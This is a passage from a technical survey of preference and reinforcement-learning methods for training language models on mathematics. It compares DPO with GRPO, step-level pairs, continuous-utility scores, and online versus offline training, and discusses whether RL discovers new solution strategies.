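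*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to prove that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent. In its example, two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. Their GRPO scores are 2.0 apart in a group by themselves, but about 0.9 apart when two worse responses are added. In DPO, the comparison between two responses never depends on the others. Without the division, the gap between the two GRPO scores would not depend on them either, and would be 0.4 in any group.

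Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use more of the samples in their online experiments with a loss called GroupDPO, which averages the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct solution with an incorrect one. It performed about as well as using a single random pair. Averaging reduces the noise from choosing one pair, but it still gives every problem the same weight, so it does not restore the information about difficulty. Adding the GRPO loss to GroupDPO restores that information, but this made no substantial difference either. The information lost by pairing therefore seems to matter little in online training on mathematics. It may matter more for choosing which problems go into a fixed dataset, which is the aim of G2D.

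### GRPO with two samples

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO does not need large groups. The usual reason for using a large group is that its average reward estimates the pass rate more accurately. Wu and colleagues instead attribute GRPO's success to the contrast between better and worse solutions, which two samples can provide. They report that groups of two performed about as well as groups of sixteen, with an eighth of the samples and over 70% less training time.

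*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares this objective to the DPO loss, with the model that generated the samples as the reference model. The similarity therefore holds for freshly sampled pairs and small updates. It does not imply that DPO on fixed pairs would match online GRPO.

Groups of two also preserve information about difficulty. A problem with a 50% pass rate gives a usable pair more often than one with a 10% pass rate, so it has more influence on training over many visits. If a researcher instead draws sixteen samples and keeps one pair, both problems usually give a pair, so most of this difference disappears.

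The GRPO runs of Lanchantin and colleagues and of Verma and Ravindran, described earlier, were less favourable to small groups.

### Where the error lies

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same score, and DPO trains the model to give the whole rejected solution a lower probability. Both can therefore discourage correct early steps because of a later mistake. Working out which steps led to the right or wrong answer is called credit assignment.

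Repeated sampling solves part of this problem. Suppose four of eight solutions begin with equation A, and three of these are correct. The other four begin with equation B, and one is correct. The average GRPO score of the solutions that begin with A is +0.25, which is their pass rate of 75% minus the group's pass rate of 50%. GRPO therefore favours equation A, even though the checker did not evaluate it.

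A single pair is less reliable. If a researcher picks one correct and one incorrect solution at random, there is a 56% chance that the correct one begins with A and the incorrect one with B. There is a 38% chance that both begin with the same equation, in which case the model can't learn from the pair which equation to prefer. In the remaining 6% of cases, the correct solution begins with B and the incorrect one with A, so the pair favours B. Online training draws new pairs, so these errors tend to average out, whereas offline training repeats the same pair in every pass through the data.

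Averaging also works poorly for long solutions, because few samples contain the same later steps. A more direct method is to stop at each step and measure how often the model reaches the right answer from there.

### Estimating the value of each step

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, used such tests to build better pairs for offline DPO. They define the value of a partial solution as the chance that the model will reach the correct answer from there. The advantage of a step is the change in value when the model adds it. A made-up incorrect solution might look like this:

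| Text so far | Value | Advantage of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 60% | – |
| With step 1 | 80% | +0.2 |
| With step 2 | 20% | −0.6 |
| With step 3 | 0% | −0.2 |

Step 2 caused most of the drop in the model's chance of reaching a correct answer, although the model could still recover from it one time in five. Step 1 was helpful, but ordinary DPO would penalise it along with the other steps.

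To estimate these values, Setlur and colleagues sampled eight incorrect solutions to each problem and then five completions from each step. They defined the first bad step as the first one from which all five completions failed. They used the incorrect solution up to and including that step as the rejected response, and a full correct solution as the chosen response. Training therefore no longer penalised the later steps, which is sensible because they may follow logically from the mistake.

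Five completions give only a rough estimate. In the example, all five completions from step 2 fail 33% of the time; otherwise, the procedure attributes the failure to step 3. According to Setlur and colleagues, counting a step as good if any of the five succeeds makes the estimates less noisy when most steps have a high value, and lets training aim for the performance of the best of five attempts instead of the average one. But they warn that with too many completions, a single lucky success can make a bad step look good.

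### The link to reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues also prove that DPO on suitable step-level pairs is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. In these pairs, two possible next steps follow the same opening, and the model sampled both. The label prefers the first step with probability σ(A₁ − A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two advantages. The DPO loss then has the same optimal policy as maximising the average, over the starting model's solutions, of

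sum over all steps of log π(step | earlier text) × exp(A(step)/β)

This objective is advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. It resembles SFT on the model's own solutions, except that steps with a higher advantage count for more.

The proof reuses the derivation of DPO, treating the problem and the opening together as the prompt, the next step as the response and the advantage, A, as the reward. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each step's original probability by exp(A/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two steps start out equally likely and have advantages of +0.2 and −0.6. If β is 0.3, as in the GSM8K experiments, the factors are 1.95 and 0.14, and the better step's probability rises from 50% to about 94%.

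The pairs in the main experiments only approximate those in the theorem. The theorem requires the worse of these two steps to win 31% of comparisons, but in the experiments the bad step always lost. The chosen response in the experiments was also a full solution rather than an alternative next step. The theorem therefore explains why step-level pairs could help, but it does not guarantee that the trained models reached this optimum.

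### What step-level pairs achieved on GSM8K and MATH

For training data, Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on datasets of different sizes and compared the results with SFT:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | Matched SFT on 2 times as much data |
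| DPO on ordinary pairs | No improvement on SFT |
| DPO on step-level pairs | Matched SFT on 8 times as much data |

Adjusting beta did not fully stop ordinary DPO from lowering accuracy. Step-level DPO improved pass@5 as well as accuracy with one attempt.

An eightfold saving in data can correspond to a small gain in accuracy. With SFT, the error rate fell in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the size of the dataset. By these formulas, eight times as much data would reduce errors by about 27% on GSM8K but only 10% on MATH. A model that got 60% of the MATH problems wrong would then get 54% wrong.

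Ordinary pairs gave a poor result in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, but offline DPO with such pairs did improve accuracy in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Setlur and colleagues' algorithm could use solutions from GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini as the chosen responses, while the incorrect ones always came from the model itself. DPO could then have learned differences in style as well as in correctness. But this would not explain why step-level pairs did so much better, because the same algorithm supplied their chosen responses.

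### The cost of the extra completions

An ordinary dataset needs no further sampling once it has correct and incorrect solutions to a problem. If each of eight incorrect solutions has six steps, sampling five completions per step adds 240 completions. Completions that start later in a solution are shorter, so if the steps are of equal length, the 240 completions contain about as much text as 100 full solutions. Stopping the search at the first bad step would reduce the amount of sampling.

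The computation needed rises quickly with solution length, because longer solutions have more steps to test and each completion is longer. For a solution with 300 steps, five completions per step would contain as much text as about 750 full solutions. A binary search would need to test only about nine positions instead of 300, but it requires that the model never recover after the first bad step, and noisy estimates can break that condition.

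The method saves on purchased data by using more computation. Setlur and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole study would take about 1,000 hours on clusters with eight H100 GPUs, or up to 8,000 GPU-hours. They also spent about $3,000 on OpenAI's models to generate data. These totals cover all their experiments, so we can't tell from them how much computation and money went into step-level pairs. The eightfold figure counts only problems written by the stronger models, not the completions.

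### Self-Explore and Step-DPO

Setlur and colleagues based their practical method on Self-Explore, in which Hwang and colleagues sampled four completions from each step. Self-Explore puts the steps before the mistake into the prompt, so DPO does not push against them. The rejected response is the first bad step alone, and the chosen response is a complete correct continuation from the same point. Hwang and colleagues tested several versions on DeepSeek-Math-7B:

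| Pairs | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Self-Explore | 78.5% | 37.7% |
| Self-Explore, but choosing only the next correct step | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Self-Explore, but also rejecting the steps after the mistake | 75.9% | 36.8% |

Accuracy depended on both halves of the pair, and was highest when the model was trained towards a complete correct continuation and away from only the mistake. On MATH, whole-solution pairs improved the starting model by just 0.1 points, which agrees with Setlur and colleagues' result.

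Hwang and colleagues found no benefit from sampling more completions per step. When they raised the number from 4 to 32 for another model, Mistral-7B, its accuracy changed from 71.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K and from 17.5% to 17.1% on MATH. If each completion from a step has a 20% chance of success, four completions all fail 41% of the time, while 32 almost never all fail. Sampling only four must therefore have led to the rejection of some steps from which the model could recover, but this apparently did no harm. Steps that usually lead to failure may be worth discouraging even if the model can sometimes recover from them.

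*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares individual steps, with a correct next step as the chosen response and the first incorrect step as the rejected one. Training on only 10,000 pairs for fewer than 500 updates raised the accuracy of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly three points on MATH. Steps from the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which Lai and colleagues attribute to the human and GPT-4 steps being unlike the model's own output. Even with finer labels, then, the pairs still need to suit the model.

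*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) criticises Step-DPO for ignoring every step except the first mistake and for relying heavily on people or GPT-4 to find the mistakes. It trains a separate model to score all the steps and uses these scores in the loss. *CPL* (2024) objects that searching around the first error explores too few possible solutions. It adds the size of the difference in advantage to the DPO loss, so a pair with a large difference affects training more than a pair of nearly equal steps. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), tree search has become a common way to find such pairs. It explores several continuations at each step and compares those with high and low estimated values.

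These methods recover more detail but give up some of DPO's simplicity. A learned step scorer needs its own training and can make mistakes. Still, newer results also favour training on critical steps. The version of DPO in *GPO* (2025) beat ordinary DPO in all seven reported comparisons, by about one to seven points. The paper also restates the link between step-level DPO and advantage-weighted reinforcement learning.

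### Pivotal tokens and several levels of detail

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes pivotal token search, a method that finds single tokens that greatly change the chance of success and uses them to make DPO pairs. The report illustrates this with a GPT-4o solution to a MATH problem, using 529 sampled completions after each token to estimate the chance of success. The initial estimate was 31%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. With five completions, the standard error would be about 21 points.

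The illustration also showed that a token doesn't have to be unlikely to be pivotal. Two tokens that the developers highlighted had probabilities of 31% and 12%, while many less likely tokens had little effect on the outcome. Because a fairly ordinary word can commit the model to the wrong method and unusual wording can be harmless, token probabilities are a poor substitute for testing how the solution turns out after each token.

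Whole-solution and step-level pairs can also complement each other. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, combined three kinds of pair. One kind compares whole solutions. Another compares continuations from a point where the failure rate began to rise. The third compares a calculation error with a correction by GPT-4. Lin used them to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7% | 54.2% |
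| DPO | 81.9% | 54.6% |
| SimPO | 82.1% | 54.9% |
| Step-DPO | 82.1% | 55.1% |
| MDPO | 83.4% | 56.5% |

MDPO also uses a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pairs. The loss comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token and requires a minimum gap between them. SimPO scored only slightly higher than DPO, so the new loss alone probably does not explain the gain.

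Lin also added the kinds of pair one at a time. Whole solutions raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 points, continuations added 0.7 and corrected calculations added 0.2. Lin credits the continuations with the largest contribution, but by these figures whole solutions contributed slightly more. All the gains are small, and 0.2 points on GSM8K is about three problems.

Corrected calculations helped more on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with harder numbers. Training on these pairs alone raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for Step-DPO. However, Lin had added training problems with more complex numbers, so the pairs resembled the test. The result is good evidence that targeted examples can fix a particular weakness, but weaker evidence that step-level labels help in general.

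### How good a correct solution is

Setlur and colleagues give an example of a poor solution that an answer checker accepts. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and already has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much, so she still needs $5. One of the model's solutions included an unnecessary step, which calculated that Betty needed 100 × 2 = $200 in total, but it ignored this figure and reached the right answer. Both DPO and GRPO would encourage that step.

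To see how much harm such steps can do, Setlur and colleagues inserted bad steps into correct solutions. Rejection fine-tuning on these solutions produced a less accurate model than SFT on the original data. Training that less accurate model on step-level pairs then raised its accuracy by more than six points.

The same completions that locate errors in incorrect solutions can also locate bad steps in correct ones. In a fuller version of their method, Setlur and colleagues also cut off correct solutions at the first low-value step and used the truncated solutions as rejected responses. This reduced the error rate on MATH at every dataset size they tested.

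The method works only if the bad step sometimes leads to a wrong answer. If the model has memorised the training problems, it may succeed whatever it writes, and the bad step will seem harmless. Setlur and colleagues demonstrated this with a small puzzle in which GPT-2 had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Only the first move from the centre was hard, since the model could copy the rest from the description of the graph. Step-level DPO greatly improved models that had received a short or moderate amount of SFT. When the starting model had trained for too long, it gave no advantage over further SFT, because the estimated value of the first move was already high.

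### Scores instead of two labels

Another way to recover information about quality is to score each solution on a continuous scale. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter language model to score solutions for correctness, efficiency and coherence. A well-reasoned solution with one small arithmetic error might get about 0.5 out of 1, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. The solutions were sampled with eight prompts that encouraged different approaches. The model being trained first learned to prefer the best approach to each problem, then learned from better and worse solutions that used the same approach.

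For a model with 8 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the results on three sets of advanced mathematics problems were:

| | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.2% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Step-DPO | 66.8% | 44.3% | 40.1% |
| Continuous scores | 69.8% | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Both | 71.9% | 51.2% | 46.3% |

The two methods worked best together, which fits the idea that they supply different information. But each test set had only 150 problems, so an improvement of three percentage points means only four or five more problems solved. The method also taught the model to choose between approaches and to learn from repaired solutions, so the scores may not account for all of the improvement.

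Mohsin and colleagues also compared continuous scores with binary labels using different amounts of data. With a quarter of the data, binary labels gave a slightly higher win rate on held-out comparisons, 46.8% against 45.6%. Continuous scores were ahead with half the data, and with all of it they led by 58.9% to 56.4%. The method depends heavily on the judge, and Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated one would add noise.

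The scores also lose much of their detail when they are converted into preference pairs. Mohsin and colleagues prove that DPO can recover the differences between scores, but the proof requires the lower-scoring solution to win some comparisons. If two solutions score 0.9 and 0.4, the lower-scoring one should win 38% of the time. Their pairs always mark the higher-scoring solution as preferred, and the DPO loss they give contains no score. As with an answer checker, the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the difference in quality is large or small.

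### Which differences within a pair teach the model

The methods so far are based on the assumption that identifying more accurately which solution is better, and why, will produce a better model. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how the chosen response differed from the rejected one. They used DPO to train Nemotron-8B, an open reasoning model, on solutions by the smaller Nemotron-4B. The four versions of the dataset used the same 3,500 maths problems but paired correct and incorrect solutions differently.

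On mathematics, the usual pairs of correct over incorrect solutions did best, with 73.0% compared with about 71.1% before training. Pairs of two incorrect solutions did worst but still reached 71.9%. The other two combinations fell in between, including the one that chose the incorrect solution over the correct one. On science and engineering questions, the results were closer still:

| Chosen | Rejected | Accuracy |
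|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.3% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.1% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.7% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.6% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns partly from correctness but more from the quality of the reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the model's improvement after training on the reversed pairs. Incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so preferring them should have harmed the model if DPO mainly taught it to reason better. The improvement may come from some effect of DPO that does not depend on which solution is better. The starting model was also strong, and the best and worst datasets differed by only 1.1 points on mathematics, so the experiment provides little evidence about weaker models, which have more to learn from the labels.

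In another experiment, Lee and colleagues always chose the response of a 7-billion-parameter model, s1-7B, over that of the smaller s1-3B, without checking either answer. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on checked solutions by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 did. SFT on the s1-7B responses made Nemotron-8B worse, so the benefit came from the comparison rather than from imitating the chosen responses. When they replaced s1-7B with stronger models, accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, but accuracy on science and programming rose steadily.

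They then asked a large language model to rate the reasoning in each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- whether it used the facts of the problem correctly
- whether its overall strategy made sense
- whether each step followed from the previous one
- whether its calculations were accurate
- whether it avoided irrelevant material

Training on the 1,000 pairs that differed most in a given quality, out of 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B responses, raised accuracy on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy there was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full dataset. Selecting pairs by whether each step followed from the previous one gave the most consistent results.

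This supports choosing pairs by the quality of their reasoning, but the main results do not include a random sample of 5,000 pairs, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from careful selection and how much from the full dataset being larger than necessary. The ratings also required five judgements of each response by a 120-billion-parameter model, which could take more compute than training on the additional pairs.

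## Whether training can find new solution strategies

A model cannot learn a strategy from labels, however detailed, if none of the labelled solutions uses it. Offline DPO therefore seems unable to find new strategies, whereas online training might. How much this difference matters depends on how new the strategy has to be.

### Rare, recombined and practically unreachable strategies

If a clever substitution makes a problem easy and the model already uses it in one solution out of 1,000, training only has to make a rare strategy common. If the problem needs both substitution and factorising, and the model can do each but almost never does one after the other, training has to get it to combine steps it already knows. If the problem needs an idea that would not appear in a billion samples, training has to produce a strategy that is practically new to the model.

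There is no sharp boundary between these cases, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model's reach relative to a sampling budget, counting a problem as within reach if at least one of n sampled solutions is correct. A strategy with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 64% chance of appearing in 1,024 samples, while a one-in-a-million strategy has a 0.1% chance.

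### The argument against fixed pairs

The claim that offline DPO cannot find new strategies rests on three premises:

1. DPO can reward only solutions that are in its data.
2. The data contain only solutions that the starting model sampled.
3. Nothing the model learns during training changes what gets sampled.

DPO compares only the solutions in its data, but training on them can also change how the model solves other problems, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. The model can learn substitution from pairs for one problem and factorising from pairs for another, and may then combine them on a problem that needs both. A stronger model or a person can also write some of the solutions, so the data can include strategies the starting model would not have produced. The only restriction that always applies is that the pairs are fixed before training, which is what offline means.

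*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that sampling from a model cannot create information, and proves that online and offline preference training reach the same result under ideal conditions. In the paper's summarisation test, however, Pythia-1.4B beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO, even though both runs used the same loss, original preferences and number of updates. The explanation the paper favours is that judging a response is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more easily from limited data. Mathematics is an extreme case because the dataset contains the known answers from the start, but sampling is needed to find out which solutions reach them.

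### One rare step and two rare steps

If a strategy has a probability of one in 1,000, eight samples have a 0.8% chance of containing it, so a typical offline dataset would miss it. With 1,600 samples the chance is about 80%. This is true whether the researcher draws them all before training or eight at a time over 200 visits to the problem, as long as training doesn't change the strategy's probability.

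Sampling early can even be better. If online training reinforces another strategy first, the probability of sampling a rare one might fall to one in 10,000, and 1,600 samples would then have only a 15% chance of including it.

Online training gains an advantage when a solution needs two such steps. Suppose each has a probability of one in 1,000, and training makes the first appear in half of all solutions:

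| | Probability per sample | Chance of appearing in 1,600 samples |
|---|---|---|
| One rare step | 1 in 1,000 | 80% |
| Two rare steps, before training | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% |
| Two rare steps, once the first is common | 1 in 2,000 | 55% |

A researcher who sampled only from the starting model would need about 1.6 million samples for an 80% chance of finding the combination.

The first step of a two-step strategy can become common only if it earns reward by itself on some problems. An answer checker gives no reward for a good first step that ends in a wrong answer, so the training set has to include easier problems that the first step alone can solve. If the second step also solves some problems by itself, offline DPO can learn the two separately, and the model may combine them without having sampled the combination. Online training therefore has its clearest advantage when the second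 step helps solve problems only after the first.

Even then, training does not need new samples at every update. Two rounds of DPO could be enough if the first round made the first step common and samples from the updated model then included the second step. A strategy that builds up over five steps might need five rounds, still far fewer than the thousands of times a fully online run draws new samples.

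### Evidence that online training mostly sharpens a model

The thought experiment assumes that online training builds one discovery on another, but the training may instead mostly make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) to versions trained by GRPO, using up to 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC23 and usually 128 on other mathematics benchmarks.

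The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In a separate run, Yue and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems:

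| | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 updates | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 updates | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 updates | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The fall in pass@256 is about 43 problems on the 821 Omni-MATH test problems. On MATH-500 it is only four problems, and pass@256 rose at first. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, while pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%.

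A base model could score well at large k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge. The pass@k curves were similar for programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

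The base model could also solve most of the problems that the trained model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar overall results. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the lost performance, so lower entropy does not fully explain the drop. Adding a small KL penalty did not help either. It left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point.

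Later work found the same pattern on easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after reinforcement learning but got wrong before it when always picking the most likely token. When its answers were sampled instead, the base model was already correct on these problems 23.5% of the time, and it solved each one at least once in 64 samples.

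Sharpening can still produce large gains. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers. Some problems involved finding the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards, and others involved finding the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. Some models learned one approach through SFT and others learned both. All were then trained with GRPO on longer problems. The models with one approach stopped improving at about 50% to 60%, while those with both exceeded 95% because they learned which approach suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new approach emerge.

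Fixed pairs should suit this kind of improvement. If a model uses each of two approaches half the time, eight samples will include both more than 99% of the time. If online training did nothing more, offline DPO would lose little by not exploring. But Yue and colleagues did not train any model with DPO, so their results do not show whether DPO would preserve pass@k better than GRPO.

### Longer training

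One reply is that most of these runs were too short. ProRL, a training recipe from 2025, runs reinforcement learning for much longer and periodically resets the reference model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reportedly learned to solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many samples.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, later checked this question by question, using 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question, depending on the benchmark. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model had missed, but missed 175 that the base model had solved.

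Results varied widely by task. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the base model succeeded 12% of the time with one attempt and the first ProRL model 96%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the ProRL model still did better than the base model at the largest number of attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model 40%.

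Some of these gains and losses must be luck. If a problem has a pass rate of one in 1,024, there is a 47% chance that one of two identical runs of 1,024 samples will solve it and the other will not. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why losses were more than three times as common. Longer training did enable the model to solve some new problems, but it left the model unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

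### Problems that require new combinations

Ordinary benchmarks may be poorly suited to detecting new skills. If a base model already has a high pass@k, few problems remain that could reveal a new skill, and its developers seldom know which methods appeared in its pre-training data. Other researchers have therefore built tasks where they control both the base model's pass@k and its pre-training exposure to the relevant methods.

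Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 ways of changing a string of letters, such as removing vowels, under meaningless names. The model then practised on problems that applied two of these functions in a row. Yuan and colleagues compared online reinforcement learning with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning and tested both on functions left out of this practice:

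| Training on two-function problems | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | 64% | 27% |
| Repeated rejection fine-tuning | 15% | At most 2.6% |

The model trained online had therefore learned something about combining functions in general. A model trained online only on single functions solved almost no problems that combined three. On problems with five functions, a model trained on both kinds of problem led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On easy problems the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues also found.

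In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a task in which they could inspect every step. They pre-trained a small model on rules for rewriting strings, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right symbol. Most test problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a" without writing "bc" first.

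The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after GRPO training it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model learned in an order similar to that in the thought experiment. It first got better at applying single rules. Shortcuts that merged several rules began to spread only after about 5,000 updates and became more common than single rules after about 12,500. A dataset sampled from the starting model would have contained very few of these shortcuts.

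The result also held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels that were too long for the ordinary method, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut in seven of nine cases, though it had never been shown the shortcut or required to use it during training.

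The choice of training problems seems to explain much of the disagreement about whether models learn to combine skills:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.
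- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used puzzles that ask for a target number from a list of others. Models learned to build expressions with structures absent from training, but had lasting trouble with some lopsided ones.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills transferred less well to combinations.

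Some researchers credit SFT rather than reinforcement learning. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to write small programs. They found that the ability to combine operations came from a few SFT examples that no shortcut could solve, and that reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the starting model mattered. In their experiments, shortcuts spread reliably only if pre-training had shown rules applied in long chains.

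As of late 2026, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Online training mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve with enough attempts. It can also build strategies that the starting model practically never produces, if the model already has the component skills and some training problems reward combining them. The experiments used specific training recipes on models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit on what larger systems can discover.

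### Whether DPO could do the same

In both controlled comparisons, the alternative to reinforcement learning was rejection fine-tuning, which also used new samples from the model as it improved, so new samples alone were not enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to incorrect solutions. Under rejection fine-tuning, the model produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid, and it was trained to imitate any that appeared in a solution with the right answer.

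Suppose four of sixteen solutions are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the correct solutions and six of the incorrect ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat the shortcut. GRPO discourages it, because it appears in 25% of the correct solutions and 50% of the incorrect ones. DPO on a random pair also tends to discourage it, because the rejected solution is twice as likely as the chosen one to contain it.

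DPO can thus filter out bad shortcuts, which seems to be how GRPO succeeded. But fixed pairs lack the later shortcuts, which become common enough to sample only after training has strengthened the simpler steps. Several rounds of DPO might provide both the filtering and the later shortcuts, but these experiments did not include them.

### Strategies from other models

Offline data also have an advantage, because they can include solutions the learner would never have sampled. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was higher than the original model's at every k they tested. This was not true of any of their models trained by reinforcement learning.

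Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and with DAPO, the GRPO variant. With 256 attempts per question, the SFT model solved at least as many questions as the original model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the SFT model 36.0%, but with 256 attempts the SFT model scored 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.1%.

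Both results come from SFT, and DPO learns from unfamiliar text differently. Wu and colleagues measured the unfamiliarity of such text using perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On AIME 2024 problems that neither ProRL nor its base model could solve, solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 had a perplexity of 8.76 under the base model, which is a geometric mean token probability of about 0.11. Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 had a perplexity of 1.82, probably in part because the base model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. After ProRL training, the perplexities rose to 14.91 and 2.20, so reinforcement learning had made these solutions less likely.

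At a perplexity of 8.76, a solution of 300 tokens has a log-probability of about −651. Suppose it is the chosen solution in a DPO pair and beta is 0.1. Once its log-probability has risen by 50 relative to that of the rejected solution, the margin is 5 and the updates have almost stopped. Even if the whole change comes from the chosen solution, its log-probability rises only to −601 and its average token probability to about 0.13. The loss is then close to zero, but the model will still almost certainly never generate that solution. SFT would keep raising the solution's probability until the model predicted most of the tokens well.

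However, the model does not have to copy the solution word for word, because a new strategy may depend on only a few tokens, such as those that introduce a substitution. Raising one token's probability from one in 1,000 to one in two increases its log-probability by 6.2, so a shift of 50 could do this for eight tokens. But the loss does not direct the shift to the tokens that matter. DPO may instead learn the stronger model's phrasing, which also separates chosen from rejected solutions.

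Experiments by Tajwar and colleagues give some reason for optimism. When the best responses were unlikely at the start, contrastive methods, which make bad responses less likely, generally did better than methods that only imitate good ones. They explain that imitation spreads probability over all the good responses in the data, whereas contrastive training can quickly concentrate it on some of them. However, the unlikely responses in these experiments were unusual in length, and an unusual length is easier to learn than an unfamiliar method of proof.

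For mathematics, it therefore makes sense to narrow the gap between an imported strategy and the model's own solutions. Tiwari and colleagues did this by using SFT before DPO, and Lin and Han did it by using minimally corrected solutions.

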